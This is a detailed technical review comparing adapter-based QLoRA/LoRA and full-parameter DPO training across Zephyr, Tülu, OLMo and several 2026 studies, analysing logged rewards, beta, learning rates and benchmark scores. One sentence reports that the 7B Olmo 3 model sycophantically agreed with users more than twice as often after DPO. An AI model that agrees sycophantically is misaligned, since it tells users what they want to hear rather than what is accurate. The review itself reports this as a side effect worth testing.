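As is usual with DPO, both runs made the preferred and rejected answers less likely, though not immediately. At step 100 of the QLoRA run, the log-probability of the preferred answers was 4.5 nats higher than under the reference model, and that of the rejected answers was 1.2 nats higher. By step 200, both were lower than under the reference model.

QLoRA ended with a smaller margin, but the logs suggest that it didn't simply make a smaller version of the change made by full-parameter training. At step 100, the full-parameter run had a margin of 47 nats, and the log-probability of its preferred answers had fallen by 41 nats. The QLoRA run reached a similar margin, 48 nats, at step 400, but by then the log-probability of its preferred answers had fallen by 60 nats, almost half as much again. This doesn't establish that the QLoRA model's own output had drifted further.

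The final margins also don't show where either run would have levelled off with more training. The learning rate falls almost to zero by the end of the schedule, which flattens the curves whether or not beta has begun to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

### What else differed

The two DPO runs started from SFT models trained with different settings. For the full-parameter model, Featherless AI's *zephyr-7b-sft-full* lists a learning rate of 2e-5, 128 examples per update and a final evaluation loss of 0.9353. The adapter version, *zephyr-7b-sft-qlora*, had a learning rate of 2e-4, 64 examples per update and a loss of 0.9502. Both models were trained on the same 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by an OpenAI model. Before DPO, the adapter model's loss was therefore already 0.015 nats per token higher, or about 4.5 nats over a 300-token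 answer.

On the preference data, the gap is reversed. The reference values above imply that the QLoRA SFT model gave the preferred answers in UltraFeedback about 13 nats more log-probability than the full-parameter SFT model did, and the rejected answers about 12 nats more. One possible explanation is that full-parameter SFT fitted UltraChat more closely and text in other styles less well, but the 4-bit weights or a difference in text processing could also contribute. Even the evaluation losses are not strictly comparable, because each depends on its own reference model.

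The QLoRA run also used half as many pairs per update, so it made twice as many updates, each at ten times the learning rate. Using the full-parameter rate of 5e-7 for both would have been no fairer, because adapters are usually trained at higher rates. But each method was run at only one rate, so we can't tell whether either was well tuned, or whether a gap between them reflects a limit of adapters or poor tuning of the adapter run.

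The remaining differences are the precision of the frozen weights and the adapter's limited capacity. A QLoRA run may fall short because the frozen weights are rounded or because the adapter's rank is too low, and LoRA on a 16-bit base would fix only the rounding problem. The handbook pair doesn't include a 16-bit LoRA run, so comparing the two recipes can't separate these effects.

The adapter's rank can be estimated from its file size. In *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora-8e0975a*, a snapshot of the QLoRA repository by lewtun, the adapter file is 83.9 megabytes. That is the size of a rank-16 adapter on every linear layer of Mistral 7B stored at 16 bits per parameter, or a rank-8 adapter stored at 32 bits. At 16 bits, an adapter on only the four attention matrices would need a rank of about 49 to fill the file, and one on only the query and value matrices would need about 98. Both are unlikely choices,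 so the adapter almost certainly covers all the linear layers.

However, Hugging Face uploaded at least three trained adapters to this repository over time, and the snapshot may not contain the one that the current card describes. File size also does not depend on alpha, so it can't be used to infer the adapter scale, which affects how far a given learning rate moves the model.

The handbook pair therefore compares two complete recipes, each from SFT through DPO. This is still useful for choosing between them, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to the adapter alone.

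### Other QLoRA runs with the same recipe

Variation between QLoRA runs is easier to judge because there are several runs to compare. One of Zephyr's authors uploaded a run with 32 pairs per update and later another, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora-fix*, with 128. There is also an outside replication, *r-zephyr-7b-beta-qlora*.

| Run | Evaluation loss | Preference accuracy | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
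| Full-parameter, batch 128 | 0.504 | 75.4% | 100 |
| QLoRA, batch 64 (current official card) | 0.547 | 74.2% | 66 |
| QLoRA, batch 32 | 0.533 | 76.6% | 82 |
| QLoRA "fix", batch 128 | 0.528 | 76.2% | 79 |
| QLoRA, outside replication | 0.523 | 77.3% | 78 |

Applying the method above to the logs of the batch-32 and "fix" runs gives β = 0.01. We can safely assume the same value for the replication, because its final figures would then imply a reference log-probability of −248 nats for rejected answers, close to the −252 of the official run. With β = 0.1, they would imply −403 nats, which is far from the value for any similar SFT model.

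Three of the four QLoRA runs have a higher preference accuracy than the full-parameter run, so the official pair of runs does not show that QLoRA loses accuracy. This is not evidence that QLoRA is better, because the accuracies seem to be based on so few preference pairs.

The evidence for a gap in loss is stronger. All four QLoRA runs have a higher loss than the full-parameter run, though the replication achieved 90% of the full-parameter run's reduction from the initial 0.693, compared with 77% for the official QLoRA run. There is only one full-parameter run at these settings, so we don't know how much its loss would vary if it were repeated. An increase of 0.02 would bring it level with the best QLoRA run, and the QLoRA runs differ from one another by more than that.

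Batch size alone seems to account for a good part of that spread. The batch-32 and batch-64 QLoRA runs have the same learning rate, and their implied reference values match to within a hundredth of a nat. Halving the batch size doubled the number of updates and widened the margin by 16 nats, about as much as the 17-nat gap that remains between the batch-32 run and the full-parameter run.

Hugging Face may have published the weaker of the two models. The official repository's history contains a run from 9 January 2024 with 1,900 steps, the same length as the batch-32 run. Later that day, Hugging Face replaced it with a shorter run, presumably the batch-64 model on the current card. The earlier card showed a smaller gap in loss and no deficit in accuracy.

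The "fix" run is harder to interpret. It made the fewest updates of the three runs by Hugging Face staff, yet ended with almost as wide a margin as the batch-32 run. Its implied reference log-probabilities are about 4 nats higher than those of the other two runs for both chosen and rejected answers, so something other than the batch size had changed, perhaps the SFT model or the text formatting. The card has no explanation of the fix.

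### Why the original Zephyr logged larger rewards

The card for Zephyr-7B-beta lists a reward margin of 3.80, nearly four times that of the handbook's full-parameter model and almost six times that of the QLoRA model. This difference could make Zephyr-7B-beta look like the most strongly trained of the three.

Its log shows that β was 0.1, as in the paper, rather than 0.01. Between steps 100 and 5,800, the preferred reward fell by 4.559 and the log-probability fell by 45.59, ten times as much. Dividing by 0.1 reverses the order.

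| Model | β | Reward margin | Preferred (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, full-parameter | 0.01 | 1.00 | −105 | −205 | 100 |
| Handbook, QLoRA | 0.01 | 0.66 | −86 | −153 | 66 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.1 | 3.80 | −45 | −83 | 38 |

Zephyr-7B-beta moved the least on these answers, even though it trained for three epochs. At step 1,900, near the end of the first epoch, its margin was 14 nats. The handbook's full-parameter run had the same peak learning rate and a quarter as many updates per epoch, but its margin was seven times as large after one epoch. By this measure, the two full-parameter runs differ more than the handbook's full-parameter and QLoRA runs do, so changing beta and the batch size mattered more than training an adapter instead of all the weights.

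Losses are not comparable across these cards either. Zephyr-7B-beta finished with a held-out loss of 0.750, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing. Its average reward margin was 3.80, and if every held-out pair had that margin, the loss would be 0.02. The actual loss is much higher because the model ranks a minority of pairs in the wrong order by large margins. About 22% of pairs were misranked, and if they account for nearly all the loss, each contributes about 3.4 on average, which is the loss of a pair with a reward margin of −3.4, or 34 nats in the wrong direction.

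In the training log, the held-out loss was lowest at step 400, at 0.496, before the model had trained on a quarter of the data. When the second epoch began, the training loss dropped from about 0.5 to 0.09 within a hundred steps, because the model was training on pairs it had already learned, and it ended near 0.005. Held-out accuracy was 78% at both step 500 and the end. The swings in between mean little, since these accuracies are all multiples of 1/64.

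Tunstall and colleagues found that chat scores kept improving after the first epoch, although by the usual standards the run should have stopped during it. The SFT model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and won 85.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. One epoch of DPO raised these scores to 7.00 and 86.1%, and the three-epoch model, Zephyr-7B-beta, reached 7.34 and 90.6%. Most of the AlpacaEval gain and nearly half of the MT-Bench gain therefore came while the held-out loss was getting worse.

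This weakens the main evidence for a gap between the handbook models. A difference of 0.04 in evaluation loss may or may not affect chat quality. In the one case where the Zephyr team measured both, one improved while the other got worse.

### The missing chat scores

In the Zephyr-7B-beta discussion thread *Did the LoRa finetuned model end up performing the same*, timlim123 quoted the paper's guess about LoRA and asked whether there was now a conclusion. timlim123 pointed out that the LoRA model had a lower evaluation loss than the full model, and another user added that its preference accuracy was much lower. Hugging Face did not reply in the thread.

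Neither observation matches the current cards, which show a higher loss for the QLoRA model and nearly the same accuracy for both. The users were probably looking at the November 2023 versions. If the full-parameter model then had overfitted as Zephyr-7B-beta did, almost any adapter-trained model that learned less would have had a lower loss without being a better chat model.

MT-Bench or AlpacaEval scores for the two current models would answer the question much more directly, but neither seems to be public. The discussion that eengad opened includes MT-Bench scores for the recipe, but they are for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which scored 4.22 after SFT and 4.35 after DPO. That model has no adapter version to compare it with.

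The QLoRA model does have scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The automated account leaderboard-pr-bot posted them to the model's page in *Adding Evaluation Results*. Zephyr-7B-beta has results on the same tests.

| Test | Handbook QLoRA | Zephyr-7B-beta |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 63.7 | 62.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 85.4 | 84.4 |
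| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42.1 | 12.7 |
| Average | 63.5 | 59.2 |

The QLoRA model's higher average comes entirely from GSM8K. Without that test, Zephyr-7B-beta would lead by 0.7 points because of its TruthfulQA score. Full-parameter DPO may have destroyed mathematical skills that the adapters preserved, but Zephyr-7B-beta also had a different beta, a different SFT model and two more epochs of DPO on data it had already memorised, any of which could have contributed to the 29-point difference in mathematics. Comparing the QLoRA model with the handbook's full-parameter model on these tests would remove the differences in beta and number of epochs, but the two models would still have separate SFT stages.

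## What did the Tülu projects measure, and what did they leave untested?

Hugging Face published an adapter version of its DPO model but apparently no chat scores for it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published chat scores comparing QLoRA with full fine-tuning for its Tülu 2 models, but only for SFT. People often cite these scores as evidence that adapters fall behind. Ai2 never ran DPO with an adapter, so the Tülu 2 results don't show whether there is an adapter gap in DPO.

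### QLoRA and full fine-tuning at the SFT stage

In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same 326,154 instruction examples, once with full fine-tuning and once with QLoRA. Each cell below lists the full fine-tuning score first.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 / 48.8 | 55.4 / 54.6 | 67.3 / 67.4 |
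| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.0 / 20.5 | 46.0 / 36.0 | 73.0 / 64.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5 / 45.7 | 49.5 / 52.5 | 68.4 / 71.6 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 46.4 / 49.2 | 53.2 / 54.6 | 53.6 / 60.9 |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | 36.9 / 31.7 | 49.0 / 39.1 | 68.5 / 66.9 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended answers) | 73.9 / 56.1 | 78.9 / 65.6 | 86.6 / 78.6 |
| ToxiGen (toxic answers, lower is better) | 7.0 / 14.7 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
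| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 40.8 / 44.6 | 55.8 / 55.2 | 62.2 / 58.4 |
| Average, with ToxiGen as 100 minus the score | 53.0 / 47.7 | 60.8 / 57.2 | 73.4 / 71.0 |

Ivison and colleagues report that the relative gap shrinks from 10% to 3% as the models grow. In points, the average gap is 5.3 at 7B, 3.6 at 13B and 2.4 at 70B.

Two of the entries for full fine-tuning appear to be errors. Another table in the same paper gives the 7B model a TruthfulQA score of 50.2 and lists 40.8 for a model trained on Ai2's older data. The 70B model's eight scores average 72.4, as the other table reports, not 73.4. With both entries corrected, the gap shrinks from 12% at 7B to 2% at 70B, so it depends on model size slightly more than the usual summary suggests.

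QLoRA trailed full-parameter training most on AlpacaEval, by 18, 13 and 8 points, and on GSM8K, by 13.5, 10 and 8.5. On MMLU it was never more than 1.6 points behind. Ivison and colleagues think Dettmers and colleagues may have found little difference between the two methods because they relied on MMLU to compare them.

The Tülu 2 paper attributes the AlpacaEval gap to the open-ended nature of the task, but answer length can't explain the whole pattern, because QLoRA did better at 13B and 70B on Big-Bench Hard, which also requires written-out reasoning. On TydiQA, QLoRA did better at every size because full fine-tuning on mostly English data did more damage to what the base model could already do. The 70B model scored 62.6 before fine-tuning, 60.9 after QLoRA, and 53.6 after full fine-tuning.

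The two sets of runs also used different settings. Full fine-tuning ran for two epochs at a learning rate of 2e-5 (1e-5 at 70B), on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. QLoRA ran for five epochs at 1e-4, on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, with rank 64, alpha 16 and an adapter on every linear layer. The shorter limit probably had little effect, since the developers had already split long chat conversations into blocks of about 4,200 tokens. The rank and learning rate are a bigger concern. Ivison and colleagues chose them in smaller experiments as the best settings within their compute budget, and Ai2 later recommended higher values for both.

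### Why Ai2 dropped QLoRA, and what it advised later

In *Camels in a changing climate*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, Ivison (2023) explains that the team wanted to fit a 70B model on a single 80 GB GPU. They began by trying to match Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, using only Alpaca's training data and a range of QLoRA settings. They matched its MMLU score fairly easily, but AlpacaEval scores tended to fall behind, and the team decided against QLoRA. They still trained and released the QLoRA models in the table, because the adapters might be useful in their own right.

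This decision is why there is no DPO result for QLoRA. Ivison and colleagues write that they did not explore QLoRA for preference training because of its "sub-par performance at the instruction tuning stage". They acknowledge that others had found it to work well with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for preference training before DPO.

Ai2 later took a more favourable view of LoRA and QLoRA. Its *Tulu 1 and Tulu 2 Documentation* says that a larger rank, such as 256, and a higher learning rate, such as 2e-4, worked best. It also says that QLoRA tended to do about as well as LoRA on an unquantized model, and that LoRA matched full fine-tuning for most purposes but sometimes fell behind, especially in long and complex generation. If this is right, rounding the weights to 4 bits does little harm, and any remaining gap comes from the adapter or its tuning. The documentation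 gives no scores to support these claims, so they are best read as the developers' experience from many runs.

The advice applies to SFT. The same page includes a script for DPO with QLoRA, but Ai2 says, "We have not trained models with this". Copying the learning rate of 2e-4 into a DPO run would be very risky. Hugging Face cut the rate by a factor of 40 between SFT and DPO in its QLoRA recipe, and Ai2 did the same in Tülu 2's full-parameter runs at 7B and 13B, going from 2e-5 to 5e-7.

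A rank of 256 also reduces the memory saving. On Mistral 7B, it gives 671 million trainable parameters, whose weights, gradients and optimizer state take 10.7 gigabytes, compared with 0.7 at rank 16. A QLoRA run with the adapter-disabled reference would need 14.8 gigabytes before activations instead of 4.8, which still fits on one GPU, but not on the smallest ones.

### Full-parameter DPO up to 70B

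For DPO, Ivison and colleagues started from the fully fine-tuned models and copied the original Zephyr settings: the UltraFeedback dataset, β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-7, 32 pairs per update and three epochs. The 70B run took about seven days on 512 Google TPU cores.

| | 7B, SFT → DPO | 13B, SFT → DPO | 70B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
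| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

The average leaves out MT-Bench because it has a different scale, and TruthfulQA because UltraFeedback contains some of its questions. DPO improved AlpacaEval scores at every model size and had little effect on most other scores, but the larger models lost much of their ability to answer questions in other languages.

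Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from length, since judges tend to favour longer answers. Answers grew by 15% at 7B and 40% at 70B. GPT-4 also rated the training pairs, so using it as the judge may bias the results towards models trained on them. Chatbot Arena avoids this second problem because its users vote on answers to their own prompts. Ivison says the 70B DPO model earned the same rating there as an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but without an Arena rating for the SFT model, we can't tell how much of that was due to DPO.

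The 70B result also comes from essentially one run. A member of the team writes in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that the first epoch raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5 points and the second by another 4. The third epoch was only marginally better, and the team chose it "for mostly vibes reasons".

### Can the SFT gap be carried over to DPO?

The SFT gap matters to anyone who plans to use QLoRA in both stages, even if QLoRA gains as much from DPO as full fine-tuning does. At 7B, DPO added 11 points on AlpacaEval to the fully fine-tuned model. The same gain would bring the QLoRA SFT model to 67%, still below the 74% that full fine-tuning reached without DPO. At 70B, the same calculation gives 87%, level with full fine-tuning before DPO.

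The SFT result is much less informative about adapter DPO that starts from a fully fine-tuned model. In SFT, the adapter had to turn a base model into an assistant that could handle code, mathematics, science and chat. DPO starts with that assistant and trains at a far lower learning rate. If DPO needs a simpler change to the weights, a low-rank adapter could be enough, even though it fell short in SFT. Good results with adapters in PPO also suggest this, since PPO and DPO optimize the same objective.

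Most of Tülu 2's gain from DPO was on AlpacaEval, where QLoRA had been weakest in SFT. An adapter that struggles to improve open-ended writing in SFT might also struggle with it in DPO. The Tülu 2 comparison is therefore a good reason to test adapter DPO on written answers rather than multiple-choice questions, but it can't be used to estimate the gap between adapter and full-parameter DPO. It also doesn't show whether an adapter would have prevented some of the TydiQA loss in DPO, as it seems to have done in SFT.

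### Tülu 3 and its length-normalised loss

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, moved to Llama 3.1 and changed the DPO loss. Their version divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens, |y|, so the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · log-ratio(y_w)/|y_w| − β · log-ratio(y_l)/|y_l|)

Dividing by answer length is meant to counter the preference for long answers. If both answers have L tokens, the new loss equals ordinary DPO with a beta of β/L. The final Tülu 3 models used β = 5, which is equivalent to Tülu 2's 0.1 for answers of 50 tokens and to 0.01 for answers of 500. Tülu 3's setting is therefore looser on most real answers, even though its β is 50 times as large.

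When the two answers differ in length, no beta in ordinary DPO is equivalent to the length-normalised version. For example, if a 300-token preferred answer and a 150-token rejected answer have both become 30 nats less likely than under the reference model, the ordinary DPO margin is zero and the loss is 0.693 at any beta. Length-normalised DPO with β = 5 gives them rewards of −0.5 and −1.0, so the loss is 0.474 and the pair counts as correctly ranked. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is 0.974 and the pair counts as incorrectly ranked. Rewards, losses and preference accuracies are therefore not comparable between the two versions. Dividing a logged reward by beta gives nats in ordinary DPO but nats per token in the length-normalised version.

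Lambert and colleagues chose the loss after trials on UltraFeedback with an early SFT model. All the runs below used 32 preference pairs per update. The score is an average over Ai2's tests.

| Loss | Learning rate | β | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | | | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 5e-7 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised | 5e-7 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
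| Length-normalised | 5e-7 | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 5e-7 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised | 1e-7 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised | 5e-7 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The Tülu researchers concluded that only the length-normalised loss improved on the SFT model. However, they ran ordinary DPO once and the length-normalised loss six times. With the learning rate and three epochs used for ordinary DPO, the length-normalised loss never beat the SFT model either. It beat the SFT model only with a lower learning rate or a single epoch, and they didn't try those settings with ordinary DPO.

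The final 8B model used a learning rate of 5e-7 and the 70B model used 2e-7, both with 128 pairs per update and one epoch. At 70B, the best rate depended on the data. On one preference mix, 5e-7 scored 72.7 and 2e-7 scored 71.2. On another, 5e-7 scored 71.1 and 2e-7 scored 74.4. The gap on the second mix is larger than the average gap between QLoRA and full fine-tuning in Tülu 2's 70B models. The tests differ, but this is further reason to doubt the comparison between the Zephyr pair, where each method had only one learning rate.

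The trials varied the algorithm, beta, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but not which weights were trained. To save memory when training the 70B model, Lambert and colleagues precomputed the reference model's log-probabilities. With this method, DPO on the 8B model took ten hours on eight GPUs, so a lab with Ai2's hardware had little need for an adapter.

### Open recipes since Tülu 3

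*OLMo* (2024) reports that Ai2's first OLMo model still used Tülu 2's settings for preference training. The next generation, OLMo 2, needed much higher learning rates than Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes trying five rates for DPO on the 32B model and getting the best result at 2e-6, ten times the rate used for the 70B Tülu 3 model. The best rate can therefore differ by a factor of ten between two full-parameter runs, as much as it usually differs between adapters and full-parameter training.

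The preference data also changed. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that even weak answers make useful pairs if one is clearly better than the other. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied this to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They took preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. More SFT on the stronger model's answers made their own model worse, but DPO on the pairs helped. DPO raised the 7B reasoning model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 69.6 to 74.6 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by about 2 points each.

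DPO had mainly improved chat in Tülu 2, but here it also improved reasoning. Ai2 had seen LoRA fall behind full-parameter training on long, complex generation in SFT, so results from short chat answers may not apply to this newer use of DPO. DPO's side effects also deserve testing, since *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO.

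Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a similar stage for a 3-billion-parameter model. It used Tülu 3's preference data, pairs from the same two sizes of Qwen3, and a DPO variant called Anchored Preference Optimization. Hugging Face then averaged the weights of several checkpoints and mixed in an earlier checkpoint at 10% weight to restore performance on long texts.

None of these projects seems to have published a matched adapter version of its preference stage, but some have released enough for an outsider to make one. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists separate SFT and DPO checkpoints for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, another open model, and Ettinger and colleagues also released their preference data and training code. Someone could train an adapter on the 7B Olmo 3 SFT model with the same preference pairs and compare it with Ai2's DPO checkpoint. Both would start from the same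 SFT weights, unlike the two Zephyr models. Ai2 tried several learning rates and dataset sizes before choosing its checkpoint, so a fair test would need to tune the adapter separately.

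## What do controlled comparisons of adapter and full-parameter DPO find?

Three studies from 2026 ran DPO with and without an adapter on the same data, so they come closer to isolating the adapter's effect than Hugging Face's model cards or Tülu 2's SFT scores do. Compared with full-parameter DPO, training with an adapter did slightly worse on GPT-2, about as well on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about as well or slightly better on Llama-3-8B in school mathematics. Each study has a weakness that could account for its result, and none compared the two methods on chat answers from a model of 7 billion parameters or more.

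### What a fair test needs

The adapter and full-parameter runs should start from the same SFT weights. The simplest way is to run full-parameter SFT once, then train all the resulting weights in one run and a new adapter on them in the other. In 16-bit precision, both runs have the same reference, so their log-ratios and losses are comparable. The preference pairs, β and the number of epochs should also match.

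Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full-parameter training, so a comparison should tune the rate separately for each method, trying a similar number of rates. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the search should extend beyond it. In Ai2's full-parameter 70B runs, changing the learning rate alone could move the average score by more than most of the gaps below.

A full-parameter run may also look weak only because it keeps its weights in 16-bit precision. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, kept 32-bit copies of the weights in their full-parameter runs because 16-bit weights lose updates at a learning rate of 5e-7. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit training format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, about 240 times that step, so rounding returns the weight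 to its previous value.

Comparisons need several seeds because two runs with identical settings still produce different models. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) compared ways of placing a LoRA adapter in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each version with three seeds. On Llama, one placement had a held-out loss 0.0057 lower than another, with a 95% interval from 0.0006 to 0.0109. The interval barely excludes zero, so three seeds were only just enough to establish the direction of a difference that small.

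The same study shows why comparing loss isn't enough. Chen and colleagues compared two Llama adapters with the same number of parameters, one confined to the middle third of the layers and the other spread over all of them. The first had the lower loss, but when two language models, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5, judged the answers, both preferred the second. The judges saw answers from only one seed. The study had no full-parameter run, so it can't measure the gap between adapters and full-parameter training, but a comparison that reports only loss could get the direction of that gap wrong.

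Comparing the models precisely with a judge also takes more prompts than most benchmarks have. If a judge directly compares the two models' answers on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.5 points. Narrowing that to ±2 points takes about 2,400 prompts. A fair test should also report KL divergence.

### Qwen2.5-0.5B: a near tie at ten times the learning rate

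Ferrara and colleagues' study has the cleanest starting point of the three, although comparing adapters with full-parameter training was a side question. They were studying how DPO absorbs annotators' biases and wanted to check that LoRA reproduced the effect before using it on larger models.

The experiment used answers from UltraFeedback, many of them signed with a first name. Simulated annotators chose between answers based partly on quality and partly on the name. On average, they favoured names that earlier research had classed as typical of women and of Black people. The SFT model used favoured names about half the time. The probability that the policy gives to these names when it signs an answer is therefore an unusually precise measure of how much it has learned from its labels.

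The full-parameter run and the LoRA runs started from the same fully fine-tuned SFT model and used β = 0.1, 32 pairs per update, 1,000 updates and the same seed. The adapter had rank 32 and alpha 64 and covered all linear layers. A separate reward model scored answers to 300 held-out prompts, with the signatures removed.

| Run | Learning rate | Woman-coded names | Black-coded names | Reward-model score | KL per token (nats) |
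|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | | 0.498 | 0.517 | −3.30 | |
| Full-parameter DPO | 5e-7 | 0.964 | 0.992 | −2.75 | 0.037 |
| LoRA DPO | 5e-6 | 0.952 | 0.988 | −2.71 | 0.038 |
| LoRA DPO | 2e-5 | 0.996 | 0.998 | −2.46 | 0.032 |

At a learning rate of 5e-6, ten times the full-parameter rate, LoRA comes very close to full-parameter training on every measure. Ferrara and colleagues describe the match as within seed noise, which is slightly generous. Their full-parameter runs averaged 0.964 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.002, and the LoRA run was 0.012 lower. Probabilities near 1 also understate differences. In log-odds, LoRA produced about 91% of the full-parameter shift on both kinds of name.

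At a learning rate of 2e-5, LoRA produced about 170% of the full-parameter shift on woman-coded names and 130% on Black-coded ones. Which method produces the larger shift therefore depends on which of the two adapter learning rates is used. Ferrara and colleagues chose 5e-6 for their later work because it reproduced the full-parameter result, so the near tie at that rate is partly a product of their choice. It shows that an adapter can be tuned to behave like full-parameter DPO, but not whether the best adapter run is as good as the best full-parameter run.

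The faster LoRA run also had the highest reward-model score and the lowest KL. Full-parameter training was tested at only one learning rate, and a higher one might have done the same, so these results don't show that LoRA is better. Faster learning also made Ferrara and colleagues' own method less effective. Their method adds a trainable parameter to absorb the annotators' bias so that the policy doesn't learn it. On woman-coded names, it removed 93% of the unwanted shift with LoRA at 5e-6 and 90% with full-parameter training, but only 72% with LoRA at 2e-5, because the policy learned the bias before the extra parameter could absorb it.

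They then used the tenfold rule to train Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B with LoRA. They recommend checking on every new model that LoRA reaches the full-parameter result, but they published no such check for these two, so the rule is based on one seed of a 0.5B model. All their runs used a single 80 GB GPU, which would not normally fit full-parameter DPO on 7B or 8B models with 32-bit copies of the weights.

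### GPT-2: a gap that existed before DPO

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, report the clearest advantage for full-parameter training. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, using a dataset of 283,011 training examples and 40,430 development examples. For DPO, the correct label was the preferred answer and the wrong one was the rejected answer. The table shows accuracy on the development set.

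| | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 89.87% | 90.05% | 0.18 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.70% | 88.48% | 0.78 |
| Gap | 2.17 | 1.57 | |

With this many examples, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.15 points, so the choice of development examples could explain the 0.18-point gain from full-parameter DPO but not the 1.57-point gap. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and chose the best epoch on the same development set, so they rightly treat such small differences as descriptive.

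Feng and Yang conclude that the choice between LoRA and full-parameter training matters more than whether to add DPO. Their results support this, but most of the effect comes from SFT. Each DPO run continued from an SFT model trained by the same method, and LoRA was already 2.17 points behind after SFT. DPO narrowed the gap, but the weaker model had more room to improve, so this doesn't show that adapters are better suited to DPO. It isn't evidence that they are worse at it either. To separate the effects of the two stages, Feng and Yang would have had to train a new adapter with DPO on the fully fine-tuned SFT model.

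The DPO settings also favoured full-parameter training. Feng and Yang tried learning rates of 5e-6, 1e-5 and 2e-5, each starting from the full-parameter SFT model, and used the best one, 5e-6, in all later DPO runs. The LoRA model therefore trained at a rate chosen for full-parameter DPO, although they had given LoRA a rate four times higher in their SFT comparison. Since 5e-6 was the lowest rate they tried, the best rate for full-parameter DPO may be even lower.

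A more basic problem is that the DPO loss in the paper has no reference model. As Feng and Yang write it, the loss for one example is

−log σ(β · (log P(correct label) − log P(wrong label)))

With only two labels, the difference in brackets equals the difference z between the classifier's two raw scores. The SFT loss is −log σ(z), so at β = 0.2 this "DPO" loss is −log σ(0.2z), which is ordinary supervised training with the scores divided by five. DPO subtracts the reference model's z before multiplying by β. If the code follows the formula, the second stage was more SFT rather than DPO. This would explain why the loss worked almost as well without SFT first, reaching 89.46%.

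Feng and Yang also trained the model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, a task much closer to normal DPO. They say full-parameter training did better there too, but the sonnet scores they publish don't include a comparison with LoRA.

### Llama-3-8B: equal or better with LoRA, with one suspicious row

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) provide one of the few published comparisons on a model of this size in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*. The paper is about a new loss, autoregressive DPO (ADPO). Ordinary DPO applies −log σ once, to the margin of the whole answer. ADPO divides each answer into segments (256 in the main experiments), applies −log σ to each segment's margin and adds up the results. They also tested cDPO, which weights the tokens in a wrong solution by how much they contribute to the error, and an autoregressive version, cADPO.

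Llama-3-8B was trained on problems from GSM8K and tested on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. The LoRA runs used rank 16, β = 1.0 and three epochs, with a learning rate of 2e-5 for DPO and ADPO and 4e-5 for the cDPO versions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Loss | GSM8K, LoRA | GSM8K, full-parameter | MATH500, LoRA | MATH500, full-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
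| DPO | 64.37 | 64.37 | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| ADPO | 68.08 | 67.32 | 21.00 | 20.00 |
| cDPO | 67.90 | 66.19 | 16.80 | 18.00 |
| cADPO | 68.76 | 68.39 | 20.20 | 19.80 |

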